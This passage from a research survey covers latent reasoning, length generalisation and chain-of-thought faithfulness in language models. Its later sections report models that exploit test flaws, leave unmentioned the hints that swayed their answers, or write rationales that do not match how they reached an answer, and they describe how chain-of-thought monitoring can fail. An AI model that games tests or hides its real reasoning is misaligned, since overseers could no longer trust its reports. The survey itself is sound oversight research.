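It also keeps the written steps. Training inserts a latent step only before tokens the model gives a low probability, which may include the answer to a difficult sum. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.8%, seven points more than with written steps alone. Replacing the latent steps with pause tokens lowered the score to 61.6%, about the same as with written steps alone, and replacing them with raw hidden states lowered it to 45.3%.

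*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the latent steps a more specific training target. Before writing a token, the model produces a series of vectors, each trained to predict a later token of the true text. The vectors can all attend to one another, so predictions about later tokens can change the choice of the current one. For example, the first empty cell in a Sudoku row might seem to allow a 1 or a 3, but if a later cell can only hold a 3, the first must be a 1.

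A two-layer transformer with lookahead solved 35.5% of 9 × 9 Sudokus, compared with 12.5% with either ordinary training or the same number of pause tokens. Adding layers did not make up for the lack of lookahead, since an ordinary 32-layer model solved 80.0% of 4 × 4 puzzles and the two-layer model with lookahead solved 93.5%. But when Noci and colleagues tried lookahead with pretrained language models on mathematics and logic, the results were mixed and roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning.

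Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ, and Coconut produces the same vectors every time it sees the same question. Zheng and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, therefore had a Llama model with a billion parameters output a mean and a spread for each vector and draw the vector at random. They build on *SIM-CoT* (2025), which supervises each latent step separately, using a second model that translates the vectors back into written equations. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is

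$$(1 + 0.1\, C) \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + 0.5 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{right format}],$$

where $C$ is the share of translated equations whose result turns up in another equation or in the answer. If the vectors for the apple problem translate to 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, both results are used and $C$ is 1.

This stage raised average accuracy on four sets of word problems from 45.8% to 47.7%. The same model scored 54.3% with written steps, but used 25.4 tokens per problem instead of 8.4.

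### Which tasks need content?

Blank tokens are enough when the work splits into parts that can be computed independently, as in 3SUM, or when the chain of steps is short enough for the layers to handle. They aren't enough for a long chain, because each result has to be fed back in at the bottom of the network before the next step can start. The result can be a vector instead of a word, if the model can read it.

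For arithmetic word problems, written steps are still the best choice when accuracy matters more than speed. They beat every method here that replaced them completely, and the one latent method that did better also kept the written steps. These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and fairly short problems, so they are weak evidence about replacing the thousands of tokens that a current reasoning model may write.

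The content of reasoning tokens also matters more during training than in use. Most of the small models that learned to work with dots, vectors or no tokens at all were first trained on written steps. The swapped-maze experiment is an exception. So are the large models that can use dots without special training, though their training data included a great deal of worked reasoning.

### What a reader loses

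If a model writes "23 − 20 = 4", a reader can see where it went wrong, but a row of dots followed by a wrong answer leaves nothing to check. The swapped traces are arguably worse, since they look like a careful search but describe the wrong maze. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) calls it ironic that researchers are asking AI companies to keep chains of thought readable just as evidence grows that these chains may not mean what they seem to.

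Some of the information can be recovered from the network's hidden states. Brauer and colleagues converted the hidden states above the dots into their nearest tokens and had a language model pick the likely intermediate values from the top 50. Its picks were right 82% to 94% of the time. In sums of two facts, the first fact appeared early in the dots, the second later and the total just before the answer. When the model being studied got the sum wrong, both facts were usually there but the total was missing, which locates the error as precisely as a written step would.

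They also copied the network's stored state at the dots from one question into another. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, so the model was using the information stored at the dots.

These problems were simple, with one or two intermediate values, and the researchers knew what kind of value to look for. The method also requires access to the hidden states, which people using a commercial model through a chat window don't have.

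## Does the learned reasoning carry over to longer and different problems?

A model that has learned to add eight-digit numbers on a scratchpad might also be able to add 80-digit numbers, evaluate a polynomial or predict the next sentence of a contract. Each of these needs a different test. For longer problems, researchers can train a model on short examples and test it on long ones in the same format. For new tasks, they have to know what was in the training data, because a large pretrained model may already have been trained on many examples of the "new" task. For new kinds of text, they should train the model on one collection, measure its predictions on another, and compare the results with those of a model trained on the first collection without generating thoughts.

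### Scratchpads on longer problems

Nye and colleagues' scratchpad models could handle sums one or two digits longer than those they were trained on. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found much weaker generalization on two other tasks, parity and short programs that set variables to true or false. The researchers fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models to give the answer directly for programs of 3 to 8 lines. The models were nearly perfect at those lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer programs. The model with 64 billion parameters did little better than the one with 244 million. Models fine-tuned to write out intermediate steps failed in much the same way.

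When a string of bits was longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the early steps. If they had learned the right step and made only occasional errors, their first few steps would have been as accurate on long strings as on short ones.

One possible cause was position encoding, the part of a transformer that represents where tokens are or how far apart they are. Training on short inputs never adjusts a model's settings for long distances. Another was the token that ends the output, which a model may learn to write after about as many steps as it saw in training. Anil and colleagues padded all the problems to the same number of tokens and kept each bit at a similar distance from its step. This helped, but the models still failed on many long strings. The researchers attributed most of the failures to distractors, the bits that a given step should ignore. Longer strings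 have more of them, and the models' attention no longer found the right bit as it had in short strings.

Worked examples in the prompt gave better results. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story about people who each flip a coin or leave it alone, and gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few short solutions to imitate. Without fine-tuning, the model still did much better than guessing at 20 flips. Fine-tuning without examples in the prompt raised accuracy on short stories but lowered it on longer ones. Perhaps fine-tuning lets a model rely on regularities that hold only at the training lengths, while a prompted model has to copy the pattern it has just read. The benefit of examples also depends on what the model could already do. Adding them to the prompt during fine-tuning helped with the coin stories but not with the programs, which the model had handled badly from the start.

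### How small errors add up

As in program tracing, even rare errors add up. If they are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. With 99% accuracy per step, that is $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ over 20 steps and $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ over 100. We can also turn the formula around to find the length at which a model still succeeds with probability $s$:

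$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length solved half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws the optimistic conclusion from this that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

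The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, and the same paper reports that real models break both assumptions. If a model that gets 99% of steps right also corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, it gets through 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. But accuracy can drop as a problem gets longer, as it did for the fine-tuned LaMDA models.

Written steps can do more harm than good. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a dataset of 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They fine-tuned pretrained models on statements with shorter proofs, then tested whether the models could tell true statements from false ones when the proofs were longer. One group of models learned to write the proof before answering, and the other answered directly.

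Writing the proof helped on varied statements with fairly short proofs but hurt on narrow families of statements with long ones. The worst case was the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two. Proofs of such statements can be exponentially long, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored up to 50 points lower with proofs than without. The proof-writing models generally made fewer wrong judgements, but they often never reached a judgement because the proof didn't end. A model that answers directly avoids that risk, and with only two options it can also be right through a shortcut.

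### Copying and finding the latest value

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist for long chains of steps, but not that a transformer can learn those weights from short examples. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised learner that is biased toward simple solutions and trains on longer and longer problems. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual position encodings, written steps are guaranteed to carry over to longer problems only for tasks in TC⁰, for which a transformer may not need written steps. On any harder task, the learner keeps failing at some greater length, however long its training examples become. The cup problem is one of these harder tasks if the usual conjecture is right.

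They trace the difficulty to two operations, the first of which is copying. The same short pattern recurs throughout a long string of 0s and 1s, so a model that uses the last few digits to find its position can lose track of it. Kraus and colleagues put a unique label, called a signpost, at each position.

The other operation is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Suppose x starts at 0 and a program sets it to 1, then 0, then 1 again. To find the value of x, the model has to pick out the last of three similar lines. If the scratchpad instead records the changes, as 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, there is one more change to 1 than away from it. The model can therefore work out by counting that the value is 1, without identifying which line came last.

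With signposts and records of changes, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length. This requires a vocabulary that grows with the problem, since every position needs its own label. In experiments with real transformers, the ordinary formats failed on longer versions of parity, the cup problem and logical formulas, and the new ones improved the results. Similar formats also helped when the researchers prompted three pretrained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

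*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) concludes from this theory that no finite benchmark can show that a model has learned a rule, because the model may follow the rule only up to some level of complexity. One of its examples is a model that learned to parse nested phrases only as deep as those added to its training data. The argument is correct, but it applies to any system that people can test only a limited number of times. In practice, it is more useful to measure how far beyond the training lengths a model stays accurate.

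### Making every step look the same

Abbe and colleagues trained a model with a scratchpad on their loop task, using points six connections apart, and tested it on points twelve apart. The model was perfect at six and failed at twelve. The input always contained 24 points, so unfamiliar input positions couldn't have caused the failure. Instead, the model had overfitted to scratchpads of the training length.

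Many procedures repeat one operation on a changing state. If $Q$ is the question and $s[k]$ the state after step $k$, then

$$s[k] = g(Q, s[k-1]).$$

In an ordinary scratchpad, the model can look back at every earlier state as it writes the next one, and may learn to depend on how many there are. The inductive scratchpad hides all of them except the last. A special token separates the states, an attention mask blocks the older ones, and the program renumbers the positions as if the last state came straight after the question. The model's input then has the same form at step 50 as at step 5, so it only has to learn $g$, the rule for producing the next state.

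With this format, the loop model could follow paths longer than those in training. A model trained on parity with up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55. For addition, one version generalized from 10 digits to 18 and another from 4 to 26, but both needed random spaces or random tokens among the digits. Someone also has to know the procedure well enough to decide what each state should contain. Anything missing from the current state is lost unless the model can recover it from the question.

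*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a looser version, in which a model reasons for a while, writes a summary and continues from the summary. On Sudoku, the total amount of reasoning grew by orders of magnitude between training and testing, but each segment stayed about the same length. The paper calls this much easier than true length generalisation, but it may be enough for many purposes.

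Rewarding correct answers can also teach a model a step it can reuse. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained small transformers this way on chains of 12 points, using only questions that needed four steps or fewer. The models then solved every test question, including those that needed eleven steps. As in the loop task, the input stayed the same size, so this tests whether the models can take more steps, not whether they can read a longer problem.

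### Learning from one's own longer answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) relied on the fact that a model can often solve problems slightly longer than those it trained on. Their training loop resembles STaR but has no answer key. A transformer with 14 million parameters first learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits from two million correct examples. It wrote the digits in reverse order, so that each carry was ready when needed. It then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, trained on its own answers together with the original data, moved on to 18 digits, and so on.

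| Task | Longest problems with supplied answers | After self-improvement | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | over 120 digits | None |
| Addition, normal order | 10 digits | about 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication, with steps | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Length and voting |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Voting |

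The harder tasks needed filters because mistakes compound. If some of the 11-digit answers are wrong, the model trains on them and does worse on 12 digits, which makes the next batch even worse. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Without a filter, accuracy on 6 × 6 multiplication was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

Wrong answers were often too short because the model had skipped a step, so one filter discarded answers much shorter than the longest in their batch. The other filter used five models trained from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. Models that make different mistakes seldom agree on the same wrong answer. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. In mazes, voting worked about as well as a program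 that checked the paths.

The model progresses gradually from 16 digits to 100, and by the last round it has trained on problems nearly as long as those in the test, though nobody supplied the long answers. The method needs new problems and a way to rank them by difficulty, which is easy for sums and hard for legal questions. It also fails if the model can't solve problems slightly harder than the ones it started with, as with multiplication without written steps. Pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved faster than the small model.

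### New combinations of familiar steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a chain of thought works only on problems close to the training data. To control that data completely, they trained models from scratch on puzzles built from two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each puzzle names two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

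The models got every puzzle right when the test used the same pairs of operations as the training. When they had trained on F1-F1, F1-F2 and F2-F1 and were tested on F2-F2, they got 0.01% right. On the rest, they wrote the correct intermediate string and then a wrong answer. The correct answers were luck, since they came from strings such as ANAN, on which F1 and F2 give the same result. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%.

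In other tests, the model had never seen one of the operations and scored 0%. Those results are little evidence about reasoning, because the training data didn't show what the unfamiliar label meant. The F2-F2 result is more informative, but a dataset with only three pairs of instructions does little to teach a model to treat the two instructions as separate. Something similar may explain why models trained only on four-letter strings failed completely on three and five letters, while Lee and colleagues' models, which had trained on every length up to 10 or 16, could handle one more digit.

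Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical bound on the average test loss:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the training loss, $B$ the largest possible loss, $n$ the number of training examples, $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails, and $\Delta$ the distance between the training and test data, from 0 to 1. If no test problem could have appeared in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound allows a loss of at least $2B$, twice the maximum. It therefore permits failure on new problems but doesn't predict it. Lee and colleagues' success with 17-digit sums is just as consistent with it.

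The current version of the study also reports the same pattern in larger models, which partly answers the objection that results from tiny models may not apply to large ones. The pattern appeared in models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two pretrained models fine-tuned on the puzzles. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on two-step puzzles only, both scored 0% on one-step puzzles.

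Size alone therefore doesn't solve the problem, but these models learned from a very narrow set of puzzles with unexplained labels. A pretrained model told that F1 meant "move 13 letters along" could use what it had learned about alphabets and codes from other text. Adding about one example of the new combination per 6,700 training examples was generally enough to restore the puzzle-trained models' performance, so they may have lacked only a small part of the skill. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles don't capture the variety of natural language and that nobody outside the companies that train commercial models can measure how far a question is from those models' training data.

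### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer in a model with much broader prior training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone, one on a larger model's written solutions and the other using GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
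|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Both copies improved about equally in mathematics, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning improved on all the other scores in the table. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found the same advantage for reinforcement learning across model sizes and families.

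As with RLP, some of these changes probably reflect answering in the right form more than reasoning, especially in conversation and planning, where the base model scored only about 10%. The paper measures transfer by averaging relative gains, and planning accounts for 87% of the reinforcement-learning gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests. The 11-point rise in programming is better evidence of transfer, since the base model could already write some working programs.

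Reinforcement learning may transfer better because it changes the model less. The model trained this way kept next-token probabilities much closer to the base model's, and in mathematics the words whose probabilities rose most were connectives such as "but" and "so". Fine-tuning also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task. However, the two models differed in training text as well as method, since the fine-tuned model imitated another model's text while the reinforcement-learning model trained on its own. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions, as STaR does, would help separate the two effects.

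### New kinds of text

There is less evidence about whether the learned reasoning carries over to text prediction. The evidence that Quiet-STaR and RLP carry over comes mainly from question-answering tests, and Ruan and colleagues' models became worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Question-answering scores don't measure whether thoughts learned from mathematics make a novel or a contract easier to predict.

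### The hope of 2021

The general habit of using a scratchpad seems to transfer, as Nye and colleagues hoped. Training Qwen3-14B with rewards for mathematics alone made it better at programming and science. After seeing a few examples, LaMDA could keep track of more coin flips than the examples contained.

Particular procedures transfer much less. Nye and colleagues' model became worse at writing programs after it learned to trace them, and Zhao and colleagues' models could not reuse an operation practised in one pair when it appeared in another. Shen and colleagues trained separate models for chess and mathematics, so neither model had to transfer a skill between the two.

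The 2021 proposal also described a hypothetical model that would invent its own way of using the scratchpad. Qwen3-14B didn't have to invent one, because its pretraining text almost certainly contained many worked solutions. Abbe and colleagues suggested a closer test for future work, in which a model pretrained on many step-by-step tasks in the inductive format would have to switch to that format by itself on a new task.

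## Do learned reasoning tokens show how the answer was reached?

Most training methods do nothing to ensure that a model's reasoning tokens show how it reached its answer. They reinforce tokens that lead to a right answer or a better prediction, and a token can do either without describing what the network computed. If a model writes "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" and then answers 9, a reader will assume it got the 9 by doing those two calculations, but it may have reached 9 another way.

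A chain of thought is sound if its steps are correct and lead to the answer, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A chain can have one property without the other. A model that memorized the answer to the cafeteria problem during training might write out both sums correctly but take its answer from memory, which would make its chain sound but unfaithful. Another model might write "23 + 6 = 29, 29 − 20 = 8" and answer 8 because of that arithmetic error, which would make its chain faithful but unsound.

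### What each method rewards

| Training | What it makes more probable | Check on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised traces | Every token of a supplied solution | Whoever supplies the solution has to get it right |
| STaR | Every token of an attempt that ends in the right answer | None |
| Verifiable rewards | The same, while failed attempts become less probable | None |
| Quiet-STaR | Thoughts that make the next few tokens of real text easier to predict | None |

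Training on supervised traces comes closest to teaching a model sound steps, but the model learns to reproduce steps from another source. It may still reach its answer in a different way, as the models trained on traces from the wrong maze must have done.

In the STaR paper, Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could choose an answer immediately and then write a rationale to justify it. Its answers could then be biased while its rationales looked unbiased. STaR will amplify any bias that helps to answer the questions in a dataset.

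*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain of thought in reinforcement learning to activations, the numbers inside the network, because training shapes both only through their effect on the final answer. Quiet-STaR's training objective doesn't reward readability either. Zelikman and colleagues expect its thoughts to be at least partly understandable, because the same network models ordinary language, but say it is impossible to know whether the thoughts accurately represent the model's internal processing.

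### Right answers with faulty steps

Besides lucky guesses, STaR's filter lets through rationales that barely support their answers. Zelikman and colleagues collected examples from CommonsenseQA. Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that it would increase knowledge and therefore chose "increased knowledge", a rationale that only restates the answer. Asked where a small dog was likely to be barking after a squirrel ran to its home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree". On GSM8K, solutions with far fewer calculations than the human ones were usually right by accident, despite mistakes in the reasoning.

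In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how common such faults were on GSM8K. They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model using only final answers, in a loop like STaR's, and another using human-written solutions. Each version wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers either took the most common answer or let the choice be made by a reward model, a second network trained to score solutions. Two raters then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions from each version, all with right answers.

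| Training and selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only, reward model chooses | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar accuracy, but training on answers alone produced many more faulty steps. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", but still gave the right answer, 12.

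The raters often disagreed, and each percentage in the last column averages a strict rate, which counts only solutions that both raters objected to, and a loose rate, which counts solutions that at least one rater objected to. The first two strict rates are 7.9% and 4.8%, or about 16 and 10 solutions out of 200, which is too small a difference to be sure of. The corresponding loose rates are 31.7% and 18.0%. Some of the gap may therefore come from clumsy wording that only one rater considered a mistake.

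Feedback on answers can also turn into something like feedback on steps. The reward model in the table was trained only to predict whether each solution ended in the right answer, yet its step-by-step predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because a network can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. When they trained the answers-only version with this reward model instead of rewarding right answers directly, the rate of faulty solutions fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to the right answer.

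A chain may be unfaithful even if every step is sound. Uesato and colleagues note that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network, regardless of what the model writes.

### Does the answer depend on the chain?

One way to test whether a chain of thought is faithful is to change it and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tests. The model was a chat assistant prompted to think step by step, and it predated current reasoning models. Its chains were usually three to six sentences long.

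The first experiment cut the chain off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. In the second, another model put a mistake into one sentence and the original model continued from there. In one problem, the answer clearly depended on the chain. The problem states that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. When the 24% in the chain was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%, which was also wrong.

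The table shows roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened:

| Test | After cutting | After a mistake | Accuracy without → with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12% | 21% | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% → 66% |
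| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

On ARC Easy, the chain rarely affected the answer, since the model nearly always gave the same one without it. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers without making them more accurate, so a chain can influence the answer without being useful.

*LIFT* (2025) gives a finer version of the cutting test, which measures the change in the answer's log-probability. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a chain with steps $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the score of step $i$ is

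$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives the 9 in the apple problem a probability of 0.95 after both sums. If the probability was 0.1 before the first sum, that step scores 2.25. If it was already 0.9, the step scores 0.05, and the chain contributed almost nothing.

A low score shows that the model didn't need the text, but the text could still be accurate. The network may have done the same two sums in its layers before writing them down. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't independently observe the model's internal reasoning to compare it with the chain.

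They also looked for hidden computation. Replacing the chain with dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the model wasn't using the extra positions for unwritten reasoning. Brauer and colleagues later found that some larger models do benefit from filler. Rewording the chain barely changed accuracy, which suggests that its usefulness didn't depend on information encoded in its exact wording.

It is hard to paraphrase reasoning without changing its meaning, though. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) repeats these experiments in several languages. Paraphrases changed the answer in 16% of cases, and deliberate mistakes in only 8%. But the paraphrases altered much more of the text than the mistakes did, despite instructions to preserve its meaning, so a changed answer after paraphrasing is weak evidence of a hidden code.

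### Hints that go unmentioned

Another test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the chain mentions it. If the model changes its answer when the hint is there, the researchers know one thing that influenced it, which the cutting test can't tell them. The score is

$$\frac{\text{answers changed by the hint, with the hint acknowledged in the chain}}{\text{answers changed by the hint}}.$$

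If hints change 40 answers and ten of the chains acknowledge them, the score is 25%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test to two reasoning models in 2025. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA with six kinds of hint, including one that exploited the model's tendency to agree with the user and others that put the answer in a visual pattern or in the question's metadata. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign that a chain is complete.

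Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the scores only modestly before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often to earn reward, its chains of thought mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. This is unsurprising if the reward depends only on the answer, because mentioning the hint then doesn't change the reward.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than size did. The low figures for Claude and R1 therefore don't apply to reasoning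 models in general, though even the best of the 12 failed to acknowledge the hint in about one case in ten.

The exact figures depend on what counts as a chain acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. He concludes that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning.

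Training models to reason seems to have helped with this. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that three reasoning models described such cues much more reliably than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other non-reasoning models they tested. They also found evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, which may explain part of the difference.

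*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain can leave out a hint and still be accurate about what it does include. As evidence, it reports that sampling more chains makes the hint more likely to appear in at least one of them. But this would happen whatever the reason for the omissions. A hint that appears in 20% of chains will appear at least once in 16 chains 97% of the time. The objection is still fair as a point about terminology, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. But a hint that changed the answer is one of the first things a reader would want to know, so the omission matters whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

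### How training changes what a reader can learn

Because full faithfulness is hard to establish, many researchers now measure monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing. The reader is usually another language model.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed this during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They trained two small reasoning models with GRPO for 800 steps on various kinds of problem. Most of their tests used hints, and the score was

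$$\text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of other cases correctly cleared}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 75% of the others scores 0.6, while one that flags everything scores zero.

| Training problems | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
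| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The chains became more informative, at least at first, even though the reward didn't depend on readability. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best score from the first 300 steps. The gains in informativeness depended heavily on the training problems and had little consistent relation to how much the models improved at solving problems. Xiong and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to the answer depending more on the chain.

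That fits the research summarized in *Of Chains and Gains* (2026). After post-training for reasoning, models follow a corrupted step less often, and reinforcement learning on outcomes raises accuracy without making the answer depend more on the chain. So a chain can become easier to read while the answer depends on it less.

Rewarding short chains makes them less complete. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to solve problems with fewer reasoning tokens. Another model rated each chain from 0 to 4 for clarity and for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained. After 200 steps, the combined score on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480, with smaller drops on two other tests. These ratings don't show whether a derivation was invented, because an invented one would also score 4 if it was clear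 and complete.

To recover the loss, Anwar and colleagues rewarded chains for being informative about the model's own output. For one question, the model writes $n$ chains $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for chain $i$ and its output $o_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right],$$

where $x$ is the question and $|o_i|$ the length of the output. Suppose there are two chains and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log 1.8, or 0.59. If both chains are so vague that the output has a probability of 0.5 after either, the reward is zero. This resembles RLP's reward, except that the model itself wrote the text to be predicted.

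This training recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80% of the token savings. On the AIME, it recovered 24%. Simply rewarding longer chains was competitive in this experiment but did much worse in the researchers' other tests.

### Reading the chain as a form of oversight

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agree that chains of thought are incomplete but argue that they are still useful for oversight. When a model exploits a flaw in a test or manipulates data, its chain of thought often makes this explicit, with phrases such as "Let's hack". According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs.

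Reasoning chains can be useful for oversight even when they are too unreliable to explain a single answer. Suppose a model misbehaves in ten separate tasks and has a 40% chance of mentioning it each time. Someone who reads one chain will probably be misled, but the chance that at least one of the ten mentions the problem is 99.4%. If the chance of a mention is 2% per task, that figure falls to 18%. These calculations optimistically assume that the omissions are independent. In Young's tests, models acknowledged some kinds of hint much less often than others, so one kind of misbehaviour could go unmentioned nearly every time.

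A chain of thought without warning signs is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, as Korbak and colleagues stress. They also call monitoring the reasoning text a fragile form of oversight. With much more reinforcement learning on outcomes, the text could drift away from ordinary language, and latent reasoning could remove it. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the incidents it examined, but expects that enough optimization pressure on the reasoning text would reduce monitorability.

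Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. OpenAI has started to do this. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues designed a broad set of tests. OpenAI has since added results to its published reports on models from o3 to GPT-5.4 and released test data.

### Are chains more trustworthy on hard tasks?

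Korbak and colleagues think chains are most reliable when a model can't do the task without them. A model has to use the text to work through a long enough series of dependent steps, such as a thousand cup shuffles. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also describes the chain as a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently hard tasks.

The intervention tests support this. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of their eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed that of the 175-billion-parameter model, which could more often answer without reasoning. On addition problems, models depended less on the chain for easier sums. *The Reliance Hypothesis* reports that answers depend more on the chain in languages with less training text, where models are presumably weaker.

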